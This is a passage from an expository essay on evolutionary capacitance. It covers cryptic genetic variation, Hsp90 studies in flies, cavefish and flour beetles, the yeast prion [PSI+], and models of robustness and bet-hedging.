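Whenever *x*₁ is 1, the output is 1, so changes in *x*₂ and *x*₃ have no effect. Gene 1 had the same influence on gene 2 in the three-gene network. Flipping one randomly chosen input in this table changes the output about 42 percent of the time. By contrast, if a gene is on whenever an odd number of its inputs are on, every flip changes the output, and no input is canalizing.

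Canalizing functions become rare among all possible functions as the number of inputs grows, yet Kadelka reports that published models of real gene networks consist almost entirely of them. Networks built from canalizing functions settle into fewer and simpler patterns than networks with random rules, and are less sensitive to disturbance. Canalizing functions may be common in the published models partly because researchers with incomplete data are likely to write down simple rules.

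A function can also resist disturbance without being canalizing. Kadelka compares two functions with five inputs. The first outputs 1 if *x*₁ is 1 or if an odd number of the other four inputs are 1, so *x*₁ is canalizing. The second outputs 1 if at least two inputs are 1, and it has no canalizing input. Yet flipping a random input changes the first function's output half the time and the second's only a quarter of the time, because several inputs in the second function can substitute for one another.

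Waddington's canalization concerns a whole developing system's ability to reach a normal result. *Canalization and Control in Automata Networks* links the two levels by treating each valley of his landscape as a stable pattern that a network can settle into. A canalizing function may help keep a network in its valley, but the table describes only what happens when an input changes under a fixed rule. A mutation can change the rule itself, as it changed *w* in the three-gene network. Kadelka leaves open whether any of the mathematical definitions fully matches Waddington's idea, and he proposes testing which best predicts how well real organisms buffer their traits.

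## Does released variation help populations adapt?

Flies short of Hsp90 can develop deformed eyes, odd-shaped wings or leg-like structures in place of antennae, none of which looks useful. According to *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, the vast majority of the forms that appear in animals after Hsp90 inhibition are harmful, although some in yeast are beneficial.

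Hidden variation might be largely harmful, because selection cannot remove variants while they have no effect. Griswold and Masel (2009), in *Complex Adaptations Can Drive the Evolution of the Capacitor [PSI +]*, accept that releasing a mixture of very harmful and mildly useful variants would probably do more harm than good.

Most new mutations with any effect are harmful too, and populations still adapt through the few that are not. The objection that hidden variants are mostly harmful is therefore serious only if they are no better than new mutations.

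### How slight expression removes the worst variants

Masel (2006), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation Is Enriched for Potential Adaptations*, argued that cryptic variants are usually better candidates for adaptation than new mutations, because few variants are completely hidden. Her example was the yeast prion [PSI+]. The protein Sup35 normally helps the cell's protein-making machinery stop at the end of a gene. In the prion form, Sup35 clumps together, and the machinery sometimes reads past the stop and adds extra amino acids. Variants in the DNA beyond the stop then take effect. They also have a very small effect without the prion, because the machinery occasionally misses the stop.

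In Masel's account, most mutations either destroy something or alter it slightly, with few in between, and adaptation comes entirely from the slight alterations. Selection becomes effective against a variant when it reduces fitness by more than about 1/N_e. Even when only slightly expressed, a destructive variant can exceed this threshold while a mild one stays below it, so selection can act against the destructive variant but not the mild one.

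Suppose a population of 10,000 has one copy of each gene per individual, which puts the threshold at 0.01 percent. When fully expressed, a destructive variant reduces its carriers' offspring by 50 percent and a mild one by 0.5 percent. When hidden, each has 1 percent of its full effect, so the reductions are 0.5 percent and 0.005 percent. If one new mutation of each kind arises every 100 generations, standard formulas give these average numbers of copies in the population:

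| How strongly the variants are expressed | Copies of destructive variants | Copies of mild variants |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 0.02 | 2 |
| 1 percent | 2 | 150 |
| Not at all | 200 | 200 |

Completely hidden variants include one destructive copy for every mild one, the same ratio as new mutations. At 1 percent expression, there are about 75 mild copies for every destructive one. Fully expressed variants have an equally good ratio, but there are far fewer of them. Slight expression therefore lets a population store many more mild variants than full expression would, while keeping destructive ones relatively rare.

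The argument assumes that variants harmful everywhere do more damage than variants that could be useful somewhere else. This is reasonable for a mutation that destroys an essential protein, but an allele that removes a fish's eyes might be very harmful in daylight and useful in a cave. Selection would tend to eliminate that allele if it were slightly expressed in daylight.

Recessive alleles also partly escape this selection. If a harmful allele acts only in individuals with two copies and has a frequency of 1 percent, only one copy in a hundred is paired with another. A 0.5 percent reduction in those individuals' fitness then averages 0.005 percent per copy, which is below the threshold in a population of 10,000. Hidden variation may therefore include many harmful recessive alleles even when selection has removed the dominant ones.

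Cryptic alleles are plausibly still expressed to some extent when Hsp90 is normal, which would let selection act on them. A few of Milton and colleagues' flies with normal Hsp90 also had an unusual number of scutellar bristles, but some of these cases were probably accidents of growth, so they are only weak evidence that the alleles were expressed.

### Variants that are useful only together

Some variants reduce fitness separately but increase it in combination. Biologists say such a combination lies across an adaptive valley, because a population that acquired the variants one at a time would first become less fit. Sexual reproduction makes the valley harder to cross, because an individual with the combination usually mates with one that lacks it, and few of their offspring inherit all the variants.

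Hidden variation can help a population adapt when variants are beneficial only in combination. Suppose each individual has one copy of each gene, and two variants each reduce the number of offspring by 1 percent alone but increase it by 10 percent together. If mating shuffles the genes freely, each variant spreads only when more than about 8 percent of individuals carry the other. If a variant's effect is visible and the variant arises in one individual per 100,000 each generation, selection keeps it at about 0.1 percent, which is too rare for the other to spread. A hidden variant isn't selected against, so it may drift to 10 percent or more before a change in conditions exposes it.

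Trotter, Weissman and colleagues (2013) argued in *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation* that cryptic variation helps populations adapt because a population carries many combinations of mutations at once. Among 200 variable sites there are 19,900 pairs and about 65 million sets of four. Any particular set is very unlikely to be useful and to spread, but the chance that at least one will is much higher. "Irreducible complexity" is a term from the intelligent design movement, whose members claim that evolution cannot produce adaptations that require several mutations together.

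The researchers simulated populations in two stages. First, they drew the starting frequencies of hidden variants from a standard model of drift and weak selection. Then they made each variant more harmful on its own but the full set beneficial, and followed the population until it had lost one of the variants or every individual had the full set. They ran at least 100,000 trials for each combination of settings and multiplied the success rate by the number of sets available.

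More than half of the expected adaptations needed two or more variants when the variants were well hidden and the population size multiplied by the mutation rate was large enough. The depth of the fitness valley made surprisingly little difference. In one group of simulations, such adaptations abruptly became common once selection against the hidden variants fell to about 1/N, where N is the population size.

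Trotter and colleagues think fruit flies meet these conditions. With a population of a million, a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 per trait and selection of 0.0001 against hidden variants, they expect about 100 million available sets of four. This figure counts all candidate sets, whether or not they would spread. Selection of 0.0001 is a hundred times 1/N for a population of that size, so the variants in this example are not especially well hidden.

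The conclusion depends most on how often a set of variants is useful. The model assigns the same small probability to sets of every size. But 200 variants form about 65 million sets of four, or about 325,000 sets for every single variant. If a set of four is 325,000 times less likely to be useful than a single variant, the advantage in numbers disappears, and sets of four also have more difficulty spreading. Trotter and colleagues acknowledge that their result could be overturned if the probability drops by many orders of magnitude as sets get larger. The simulations show that crossing valleys in this way is possible, but they cannot establish how often sets of variants are useful.

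The variants in the model also remain exposed until selection and drift have fixed or eliminated them, but a shortage of Hsp90 may end much sooner. Masel notes that a capacitor has to expose variants long enough for genetic assimilation to occur, and that we don't know whether a shortage of Hsp90 lasts that long.

### Stored variation in test tubes and bacteria

Experimenters can test whether stored variation speeds up adaptation by building up hidden variants in one population but not in another, then giving both the same new task. Hayden and colleagues did this in 2011 with ribozymes, which are RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. They first copied the molecules with frequent errors and kept those that still worked on the original target molecule. According to a description from the University of Lausanne (2012), they then gave the tenth-generation populations a new target with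 one chemical bond of a different type. The control was the uniform population they had started with.

*Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* reports that the populations with much cryptic variation adapted six times faster than those with little. Some of the stored variants were evidently already suited to the new target, although they had made little difference on the old one.

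Zheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in 2019. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Hidden genetic variations power evolutionary leaps* (2019), the team introduced mutations into the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein and discarded any bacteria that were not yellow enough. The gene became more diverse while the colour stayed the same. The team then selected for green fluorescence in these populations and in controls without the added variation. The populations with stored variation evolved greener proteins than any in the controls, and did so by more varied genetic routes.

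In both experiments, the researchers exposed the variants by changing what selection favoured, rather than by impairing a capacitor, a gene that hides the effects of variants. The experiments are good evidence that a store of variants can help a population adapt, but they did not test whether Hsp90 maintains such a store or releases it at a useful time.

These experiments also don't test Masel's claim about the quality of the variation, because the controls had little variation. A suitable control would carry just as many mutations, none of them previously filtered by selection.

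More stored diversity does not always bring faster adaptation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment on *E. coli* with one or two copies of a fluorescent protein gene. A spare copy should let mutations accumulate harmlessly, and the populations with two copies did become more diverse. But they did not consistently evolve a new colour faster, often because one copy stopped working before it could acquire a new function.

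### Smaller eyes in cavefish and flies

In animals, the evidence that Hsp90 hides useful variation comes mostly from studies of eyes. The fish *Astyanax mexicanus* lives in surface rivers and in caves, and the cave populations have lost their eyes. Eyes take a lot of energy to build and maintain, so losing them is probably an advantage in the dark. In 2013 Rohner and colleagues inhibited Hsp90 in surface fish and found that eye size became more variable. They suggested that such hidden variation had helped the ancestors of cavefish lose their eyes.

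The Santa Fe Institute goes further, stating that cryptic variation helps fish adapt to caves. The experiment alone supports only the weaker claim that surface fish have the necessary sort of variation. To show that cavefish adapted through this variation, researchers would need to find the alleles that cause it in surface fish and match them to the alleles that reduce the eyes of cavefish. In the beetle study, the genetic basis of the Hsp90-dependent variation remained unknown.

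Carey and colleagues selected for a deformed eye in fruit flies and found that the trait was neutral, with no benefit in any environment they tested. This is a mild counterexample to the view that released traits are nearly always harmful, but it does not show that they can be adaptive.

### Reduced eyes in flour beetles

*HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* is the most complete attempt to connect Hsp90 to both a gene and a benefit in an animal. The researchers used red flour beetles (*Tribolium castaneum*) from a stock collected in Croatia in 2010 and kept in large populations. They injected male pupae with double-stranded RNA matching *Hsp83*, the beetle's main Hsp90 gene. This method, RNA interference, makes cells destroy the gene's messenger RNA, so they produce less of the protein. The adult males then mated with untreated females.

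Many of the offspring had malformed legs, but the malformation was not heritable. The researchers mated 15 pairs of these offspring. In the next generation, 32 of 757 adults had reduced eyes, a trait not seen in the stock before. All 32 belonged to two families, in which 25.5 and 29.4 percent of the beetles were affected. When reduced-eye beetles from later generations mated with each other, all their offspring had reduced eyes, as expected if a single recessive allele causes the trait.

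The researchers also produced reduced eyes by feeding larvae 17-DMAG, a drug related to geldanamycin. This time the trait appeared in the treated beetles' own offspring, in 39 of 764 at the high dose and 1 of 226 at the low dose. When they repeated the experiment twice at the high dose, they found reduced eyes in the second generation, in 12 of 1,905 beetles in one repeat and 7 of 712 in the other.

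The affected adults' eyes were less than half the normal size and had about 75 percent fewer facets. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers bred families that contained both normal and small-eyed beetles and paired siblings with the same kind of eye. They kept some pairs in constant light and others in a normal cycle of light and dark.

| Average number of adult offspring per pair | Reduced eyes | Normal eyes |
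|---|---|---|
| Constant light | 24.3 | 18.3 |
| Light and dark cycle | 21.0 | 20.4 |

In constant light, reduced-eye pairs had about a third more offspring, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference under the normal light cycle was not statistically significant. In mixed lines kept under normal conditions, the trait stayed at 10 to 28 percent for seven generations, with no tendency to spread or disappear, so it does not appear to be harmful there.

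Comparing siblings removes most other genetic differences, but not those close to the eye gene. Beetles that inherit two copies of the reduced-eye allele also inherit the neighbouring stretch of chromosome, which may carry an allele that improves fertility in constant light. The beetles also had too little flour to burrow into, whereas in a grain store normal-eyed beetles might avoid the light.

Even with a benefit of this size, a rare recessive allele would spread slowly. If the allele starts at 3 percent in a large population that mates at random, fewer than one beetle in a thousand has two copies. Even if those beetles have a third more offspring, the allele takes about a hundred generations to reach 50 percent. It would spread much faster in a population where relatives often mate with each other.

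### From reduced eyes to *atonal*

After 51 generations, the researchers sequenced pools of 50 reduced-eye and 50 normal-eyed beetles from a line founded by RNA interference and from one founded with the drug. In both lines, the reduced-eye and normal-eyed beetles differed most at the same place on one chromosome. They expanded this region to include 12 genes and used RNA interference to reduce the activity of six of them.

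Reducing the activity of *atonal*, a gene needed to form light-sensing cells, produced the same reduced eyes in 52 to 74 percent of adults in three experiments, and in 41 percent when the researchers targeted a different part of the gene. *Atonal* was also less active than normal in the reduced-eye lines. In ordinary larvae, halving the activity of *Hsp83*, which encodes Hsp90, lowered the activity of *atonal* by about 70 percent.

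The DNA difference that causes the trait is still unknown. None of the variants in *atonal* itself changes the protein or consistently distinguishes reduced-eye from normal-eyed beetles. The researchers suspect a variant in nearby DNA that controls the gene. The mapping makes *atonal* a strong candidate, but proof would require putting the variant into normal beetles and reproducing the trait.

### Could the matings alone have exposed the allele?

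The proportions in the two affected families, 25.5 and 29.4 percent, are close to the 25 percent expected when both parents carry one copy of a recessive allele, and they could arise without a shortage of Hsp90. If one of the original beetles was a carrier, half of its offspring would be too, and a mating between brother and sister would pair two carriers one time in four. Eight such matings would produce two affected families on average. The trait also appeared among the descendants of normal-legged siblings from the same treated family, as expected if the family carried the allele.

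Control beetles in the experiment received RNA matching a bacterial gene, which controls for effects of the injection. It controls less well for this explanation, because a rare allele may by chance be present in a few treated families and absent from the control families. If each family had a 2 in 15 chance of showing the trait regardless of treatment, 15 independent control families would all lack it about 12 percent of the time.

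The repeated drug experiments show that more than one family carried the allele. Crosses between the RNA and drug lines produced only offspring with reduced eyes, so the same gene was responsible in both lines. An allele already in the stock explains this better than two new mutations or transposable-element insertions in the same gene.

Inbreeding could still explain the frequencies in the two repeats. If the second generation came from matings between brothers and sisters, an allele with a frequency of 2.3 to 3.5 percent in the stock would produce reduced eyes in 0.6 to 1 percent of the beetles, as observed. Under random mating, about one stock beetle in 800 to 1,900 would have reduced eyes, and researchers could easily have overlooked it.

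The first drug experiment is much harder to explain in this way, because the trait appeared one generation earlier. At these allele frequencies, matings between unrelated stock beetles would produce at most about one affected beetle among 764, but the researchers found 39. Several pairs of carriers would have had to mate by chance, unless many of the beetles were close relatives. This result is the study's best evidence that inhibiting Hsp90 did more than start a series of matings, although in the repeats the researchers did not report the trait until a generation later.

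Crosses to untreated stock beetles are evidence against a simple capacitor explanation. In the second generation after such a cross, most families had about 25 percent reduced-eye offspring, even though their Hsp90 had not been recently impaired. The pure reduced-eye lines also had normal *Hsp83* activity. Normal Hsp90 therefore does not hide the allele in beetles with two copies, at least in these lines. The allele being recessive and rare is enough to explain why it was not seen in the original stock.

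The trait was not inherited exactly like a recessive allele. A few beetles in the first generation after a cross to the stock had reduced eyes, although all should have carried only one copy of the allele. When two presumed carriers mated, 19.4 percent of their offspring had reduced eyes under the normal light cycle and 25.4 percent in constant light. The researchers infer that altered chromatin also affects the trait, which might explain how Hsp90 inhibition in one generation could influence the next. The results could also mean only that the allele's effect varies with conditions.

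A clearer test would start with untreated beetles from the original stock that have two copies of the allele. If Hsp90 normally hides the allele, these beetles should have normal eyes, and some of them or their offspring should develop reduced eyes after Hsp90 inhibition. If dominance alone hid it, they should already have reduced eyes. Researchers could find these beetles if they identified the variant near *atonal*.

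## Did capacitance evolve because it speeds adaptation?

Hsp90 could hide alleles that are sometimes useful, such as one for small eyes, without having evolved to store them. Flies with two mutant copies of the Hsp90 gene die, so selection would preserve the gene even if it never hid anything. An explanation of capacitance has to account for something more specific, such as why a gene reduces the effects of mutations or why stress interferes with this effect.

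Under the by-product hypothesis, a capacitor interacts with many other genes as part of its normal function. Impairing it therefore changes the effects of variants in those genes, but selection never acted on this consequence. Under the robustness hypothesis, selection favoured alleles that made mutations less harmful. This allowed hidden variants to accumulate, and they are released as a side effect when the buffer fails. Under the switch hypothesis, selection favoured the ability to alternate between hiding and releasing variants because lineages with this ability adapted faster.

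| Hypothesis | Which genes should be capacitors? | Average effect of new mutations when the gene is impaired | When are variants released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | Many genes of unrelated kinds | Could rise, fall or stay the same | Whenever the gene fails |
| Robustness | Genes that reduce the harm mutations do | Rises | Whenever the buffer fails |
| Switch | Genes or proteins with a reversible state | No clear prediction | At a rate, or in conditions, suited to how often new forms help |

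Kadelka lists similar explanations for canalization and notes that they are not mutually exclusive. For instance, buffering might begin as a by-product, and selection might later adjust how easily it fails.

### A side effect of ordinary work

If capacitance is a by-product, there should be many capacitors, as in the network simulations of Bergman and Siegal, where deleting almost any gene exposed hidden differences. Searches in living organisms also suggest that capacitors are common. Masel cites a survey of the fly genome in which researchers deleted one region at a time and found many whose loss reveals cryptic variation, though Hsp90 was not among them. Siegal and Masel add that chaperones were not especially common among the genes that keep yeast cell shape steady. They ask whether Hsp90 would stand out if experimenters impaired every other gene in the same way, and whether biologists'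 interest in it may be a historical accident.

Partridge and Barton (2000), in *Evolving evolvability*, favoured the by-product hypothesis because it was simpler. Disrupting the way cells use their genes should make individuals more variable whether or not the variability is useful. Nelson and Masel (2018), in *Evolutionary Capacitance Emerges Spontaneously during Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, went further and described capacitance "without a capacitor", in which a change of environment unmasks hidden variation and no special gene is needed.

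Researchers still sometimes infer an adaptive strategy when removing a regulator produces new forms. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* normally swims with a single flagellum, a rotating filament. In *The FleQ-FleN circuit balances flagellar number against fitness in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2026), Migueles-Lozano, Asp and colleagues deleted a gene that restrains flagellum production, and many cells grew more than four flagella. When the researchers selected for swimming in a stiffer gel, all eight of the improved strains sequenced had the same mutation in that gene. They suggest that the circuit may be an evolutionary capacitor. But the experiments began with one strain and produced new mutations, so they don't show that the circuit hides existing variants. Deleting any gene that limits the number of flagella would also produce more of them.

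The by-product hypothesis is hard to refute because it is compatible with almost any pattern of release. Evidence against it would have to be a feature that the gene's other functions do not explain. De Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003), in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness*, suggest that a buffer with no other function, especially one that otherwise reduces fitness, would be excellent evidence that selection had favoured buffering. Hsp90 is a poor candidate because cells need it even without stress.

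### Why selection for robustness is usually weak

Geneticists had a similar argument about dominance around 1930. R. A. Fisher thought selection had directly favoured genes that hid the effects of harmful alleles. Sewall Wright thought dominance followed from the chemistry of enzymes. The output of a chain of reactions levels off as an enzyme becomes more active, so halving its activity may make little difference. J. B. S. Haldane proposed that selection had favoured alleles that made more enzyme than the organism needs under usual conditions, as a margin of safety, so that one working copy would usually be enough. De Visser and colleagues sort explanations of robustness into the same three types: direct selection, an unavoidable result of how the trait works, and a side effect of protection against the environment.

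Direct selection for a buffer is weak because new mutations are rare. Suppose mutations that affect a trait arise in one offspring in 1,000, in a population with one copy of each gene. If each mutation reduces its carriers' reproduction by 1 percent, selection removes it slowly, and about 10 percent of individuals carry one. If each reduces reproduction by 10 percent, only about 1 percent of individuals do. In both cases, mutations lower the population's average reproduction by 0.1 percent, the same as the mutation rate, so even a perfect buffer could not raise average reproduction by more than 0.1 percent.

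Wagner and colleagues found that selection does not necessarily canalize the most important traits most strongly. Selection for buffering depends on how much genetic variation there is to buffer, and very strong stabilizing selection removes most of it. In a typical trait, each generation's new mutations add about a thousandth as much variance as the environment does. They concluded that genetic canalization of such traits would evolve too slowly to matter over short evolutionary periods.

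Proulx and Phillips (2005), in *The Opportunity for Canalization and the Evolution of Genetic Networks*, derived a general upper limit on this kind of selection. Let L be the load, the proportion by which some disturbance reduces average fitness, and let μ be the rate at which mutation disables the buffering gene itself. When both are small, the buffering gene's advantage can be no larger than about

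s = L − μ

If the buffer protects against mutations in a single gene, L is about as large as μ, and the advantage, *s*, is close to zero. If it protects against mutations in 100 genes, each with a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000, L is 0.001 and *s* is 0.00099. Selection can act on an advantage of this size in populations well above 1,000.

A chaperone with hundreds of clients could therefore be under appreciable selection for robustness. The limit on this selection, however, assumes that the chaperone hides all the harm from mutations and makes none of them worse. In yeast, inhibiting Hsp90 did not increase the average effect of new mutations on cell shape, so the main prediction of the robustness hypothesis fails for that trait. The hypothesis could still hold for growth or for traits of flies and plants.

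Simulations with high mutation rates can make robustness seem easier to evolve than it is. In Siegal and Bergman's simulations, where about one offspring in ten had a mutation, robustness raised survival by roughly 2 percent. With one mutation per 1,000 offspring, the same robustness would raise survival by only about 0.02 percent.

Whether a buffering allele can spread also depends on how the population reproduces. In a clonal population, a buffer that only partly hides the harm from mutations lets mutants survive longer, but their lineages still die out. The surviving lineages descend from unmutated individuals, which the buffer does not help, so the allele gains little advantage unless mutations often reverse. In a sexual population, a buffering allele keeps moving into new combinations of genes, and de Visser and colleagues explain that it can spread if it helps enough of the mutants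 that inherit it.

### Protection from the environment

The mutation rate does not limit how often the environment disturbs development. If one individual in ten experiences a hot spell that cuts its reproduction by 20 percent, average reproduction falls by 2 percent, which is twenty times the drop in the example with mutations. An allele that protects development from heat can therefore have a large advantage. If heat and mutations disturb development in similar ways, the same allele will also hide the effects of mutations, even though selection for hiding them is negligible.

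Meiklejohn and Hartl argued in 2002 that buffering against mutations evolved as a by-product of buffering against environmental change. De Visser and colleagues note that the environment typically contributes 100 to 1,000 times as much variance to a trait as one generation of new mutations. Models of RNA folding also support this explanation, because molecules that keep their shape when the temperature changes tend to keep it when they mutate. Chaperones seem to fit it too, since cells need help with protein folding most when they are hot, and a mutation can destabilize a protein much as heat does.

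Lehner found that protection against one kind of disturbance usually extends to others, though the yeast histone H2A.Z is an exception. The evidence that Hsp90 protects against disturbance is mixed even for chance events. A study from 2000, cited by De Visser and colleagues, found that a shortage of Hsp90 did not increase the differences between a fly's left and right sides, but Milton and colleagues later found that it did.

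Whatever genetic buffering Hsp90 provides most plausibly evolved as a by-product of selection for protection against heat and other stresses. This explanation doesn't require mutations to be frequent or the release of their effects to be beneficial. It also gives no reason to expect the buffer to fail when releasing variation would help. If anything, selection should favour a supply of Hsp90 that does not run out under stress.

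### What a switch needs

Selection cannot preserve an allele because it will be useful later. An allele that promotes switching spreads only if its carriers leave more descendants, taking good and bad times together. The case for the switch therefore depends on five premises:

1. Environments change often enough for new forms to be useful.
2. Some of the variants that a switch releases help in the new environment.
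3. Release lasts long enough for genetic assimilation.
4. Once assimilation is complete, the release can be reversed, which hides the harmful variants again.
5. The allele that causes switching stays with the lineages that benefit from it.

The evidence from yeast, bacteria and ribozymes makes the second premise believable, at least for some populations. The other premises concern timing and inheritance, and Masel compares the timing problem to seed dormancy. An annual plant leaves more offspring in a good year if all its seeds germinate at once, but one bad year could then kill them all. Biologists use the term bet-hedging for accepting lower average success in exchange for a smaller risk of disaster.

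Suppose 1 percent of the cells in one yeast strain switch in each generation, while a second strain never switches. Switched cells die in ordinary times, but all of them survive a crisis that kills 99.9 percent of other cells. In each ordinary generation, the switching strain shrinks by 1 percent relative to the other. In a crisis, about 1.1 percent of its cells survive: the 1 percent that switched and 0.1 percent of the rest. Only 0.1 percent of the second strain survives, so each crisis increases the switching strain's relative size about elevenfold.

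| Ordinary generations before each crisis | Switching strain relative to the other, just before the crisis | Just after the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 4.0 |
| 238 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0005 |

The switching strain grows fourfold relative to its rival in each cycle if a crisis comes after every 100 generations, but shrinks about 2,000-fold if one comes after every 1,000 generations. The two strains break even when crises are about 238 generations apart.

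Populations grow by multiplication, so the two strains should be compared by the geometric mean of their survival rates. Over a cycle of 100 ordinary generations and one crisis, this is the 101st root of the product of the 101 survival rates. It is 93.4 percent per generation for the strain that never switches and 94.7 percent for the one that does. An ordinary average would wrongly favor the strain that never switches, at 99 percent to 98 percent.

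The best rate of switching depends on how often crises occur. *Stochasticity in the Genotype-Phenotype Map* reports the general result that the chance of adopting a form should match the chance that the environment favours it. In the example, the best rate is about 0.9 percent if a crisis occurs every 100 generations. If one occurs every 1,000 generations, no rate of switching is worthwhile, because the few ordinary cells that survive anyway are enough. The result also assumes that the environment changes too quickly for new mutations to provide the needed adaptation.

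A capacitor is a riskier bet than a dormant seed, because dormancy reliably protects a seed from drought, whereas released variants may be useless. Suppose switched cells have a helpful variant in only one crisis out of ten and otherwise survive no better than unswitched cells. If a crisis comes after every 100 generations, switching helps only about once in 1,000 generations, and the switching strain loses as badly as in the table's last row.

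Selection may also be too weak to produce the best switching rate if a population seldom encounters the environment in which switching helps, as King and Masel (2007) point out in *The Evolution of Bet-Hedging Adaptations to Rare Scenarios*. *Evolutionary capacitance may be favored by natural selection* (2005) reports that selection for releasing hidden variation can nevertheless overcome drift. In sufficiently large populations, the best rate is about 1/N, or roughly one individual per generation in the whole population. A rate this low does very little harm while conditions stay the same.

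### The yeast prion [PSI+]

The yeast prion [PSI+] is the best candidate for a switch that evolved because it releases cryptic genetic variation. When the protein Sup35 clumps into this form, cells more often read past the stop signals at the ends of genes. The clumps convert newly made Sup35 to the same form, so the state lasts, and cells pass it to their daughters through the cytoplasm without any change in DNA. Cells occasionally lose the prion.

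Griswold and Masel (2009), in *Complex Adaptations Can Drive the Evolution of the Capacitor [PSI+]*, estimate that the cell's machinery misses about 0.3 percent of stops without the prion and 1 percent with it. The prion therefore produces slightly more of many lengthened proteins at once. If one of these helps, adaptation could proceed as follows:

1. A cell acquires the prion, and its descendants multiply because they make a little of the useful protein.
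2. In one of these descendants, a mutation destroys the stop at the end of the relevant gene, so the cell makes the useful protein in quantity, with or without the prion.
3. A later descendant loses the prion. The other stops work normally again, and the harmful lengthened proteins nearly disappear.

The prion serves as a stopgap until the right mutation arises. Griswold and Masel assume that the prion appears in about one cell in 100,000 per generation, whereas a mutation destroys a particular stop codon about 1.3 times in a billion cell divisions. A later measurement put the prion's rate much lower, at about 6 in 10 million, but this is still more than 400 times the mutation rate.

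[PSI+] thus meets the conditions of persistence and reversibility. Some evidence suggests that it can also be useful. Partridge and Barton describe an experiment in which True and Lindquist compared pairs of yeast strains that differed only in whether they had the prion. The prion changed growth in nearly half of 150 tests. According to *Prion Switching in Response to Environmental Stress*, the new traits were advantageous in up to about a quarter of the conditions in which they appeared. The same article reports that extensive sampling of wild baker's yeast had found no strain with the prion. Later work found it in the wild, but rarely, which suggests that it is harmful most of the time.

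Masel and Bergman (2003), in *The Evolution of the Evolvability Properties of the Yeast Prion [PSI+]*, compared two explanations for why all baker's yeast can form the prion. The ability could have spread by chance or because it helped lineages adapt. In their model, the second explanation is more likely if reading past stop codons becomes useful at least once every million years.

A million years is a generous allowance, but the comparison leaves out the strongest rival explanation, that selection may have preserved the prion-forming part of Sup35 because it does something else. Partridge and Barton note that deleting this part affected growth as well as preventing the prion from forming, so it may well have another role, although the cells' survival at first suggested that it didn't. *Assessment of Inactivating Stop Codon Mutations in Forty Saccharomyces cerevisiae Strains* reports that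 diverse fungi have kept this part of the protein, which is evidence that it is useful but doesn't show what it is used for. The paper also reports that biologists still disagree over whether the prion is a disease of yeast or sometimes a benefit.

### What sex does to the switch

The fifth premise may fail in sexual populations. Some alleles raise the mutation rate throughout the genome, and in a clonal population such an allele can spread along with a beneficial mutation it has caused. Sexual reproduction soon separates the two, and selection then acts against the allele because of the harmful mutations it causes.

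The prion is better protected, because its useful effects depend on its presence until assimilation is complete. But a strain that never forms the prion can acquire it by mating with one that does, and so gain its benefits without suffering the harm when it forms and doesn't help. This is why Griswold and Masel call an allele that prevents prion formation a "cheater."

They simulated a population of 5 million cells in which this allele competed with one that permits the prion, each starting at 50 percent. Sex produced one offspring in 1,000, the rate researchers estimate for a wild relative of baker's yeast, and only 1 percent of those came from random mating. Random mating therefore produced about one offspring in 100,000, so the cheater had few chances to acquire the prion.

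The alternative environment, in which the prion could be useful, arrives on average once in 100,000 generations and lasts about 100,000 generations. In the ordinary environment, the permissive allele loses roughly one descendant in 100,000 per generation to harmful prions. Over 100,000 generations, this reduces its numbers relative to the cheater's to about 37 percent of their starting value. When the alternative environment arrives, cells with the prion multiply, and because most of them carry the permissive allele, it becomes more common too.

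The permissive allele usually became more common over 500,000 generations, but only when adaptation required two lengthened proteins that worked together. If one was enough, selection did not favour the allele. The population has about 10 million copies of each gene, so a mutation that destroys a given stop codon arises in some cell about once every 80 generations, and the population can adapt without the prion. Two such mutations are very unlikely to be in the same cell at the start, whereas a cell with the prion reads through both stop codons immediately.

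The result held when the share of offspring produced by sex was ten times higher. When that share was 10 percent, the permissive allele gained only if the new adaptation had a large benefit. The allele could succeed even if opportunities to adapt came only once in about 500,000 generations, but it failed if they ended before the useful forms could spread. It also succeeded more often than a neutral allele when it began as a single new mutation, so the outcome does not depend on the artificial starting frequency of 50 percent.

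Selection could therefore have maintained the yeast switch despite sex, if yeast sometimes needs two changes at once. The simulation assumes this need, so it isn't evidence for it. Partridge and Barton had already objected to a similar assumption by True and Lindquist. They saw no evidence that the separate steps towards a complex adaptation are harmful, and argued that natural selection acts on changes one at a time. Trotter and colleagues' conclusion also depended on how often combinations of changes are useful.

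The timing of the switch provides some further evidence. Griswold and Masel report that stress can make the prion appear up to 60 times as often, as one would expect if selection had shaped the switch to release variants when they are most likely to help. But stress also makes proteins misfold, and that alone may explain why Sup35 clumps more often.

Partridge and Barton proposed testing the switch hypothesis directly by having strains with and without the prion-forming region of Sup35 compete in constant and changing environments. If the hypothesis is right, strains with the region should do better in changing environments, and the advantage should depend on the prion. Deleting the whole region affects growth in other ways, so a smaller mutation that blocks only the prion would make a better comparison.

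### Does Hsp90 have a comparable switch?

Siegal and Masel concluded that none of Hsp90's proposed effects clearly meets both conditions, persistence and reversibility. The table also includes the yeast prion for comparison.

| Source of new forms | Does it last long enough for assimilation? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast prion | Yes, if the useful environment lasts | Yes |
| Existing variants exposed by a shortage of Hsp90 | Unknown | Yes, when Hsp90 recovers |
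| New transposable-element insertions | Yes | No |
| Gain or loss of chromosomes | Possibly | Sometimes |

An Hsp90 shortage caused by heat may end within a generation, before selection can make a newly exposed allele common. Suppose the shortage exposes a useful allele carried by 1 percent of a haploid population, and carriers then leave 20 percent more offspring. The allele's frequency would rise to only about 1.2 percent after one generation and would take about 25 generations to reach 50 percent. Repeated short episodes could produce the same increase if the allele had no effect between them, but frequent shortages would also leave less hidden variation to release.

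In laboratory studies of assimilation, researchers avoid this difficulty by repeating the stress or by breeding only from affected animals. In the wild, the stress may not recur, and unaffected animals may breed too. Siegal and Masel mention that a released form could also help without assimilation if it lasted only as long as the stress. A temporary shortage would then be useful but would not produce a lasting adaptation.

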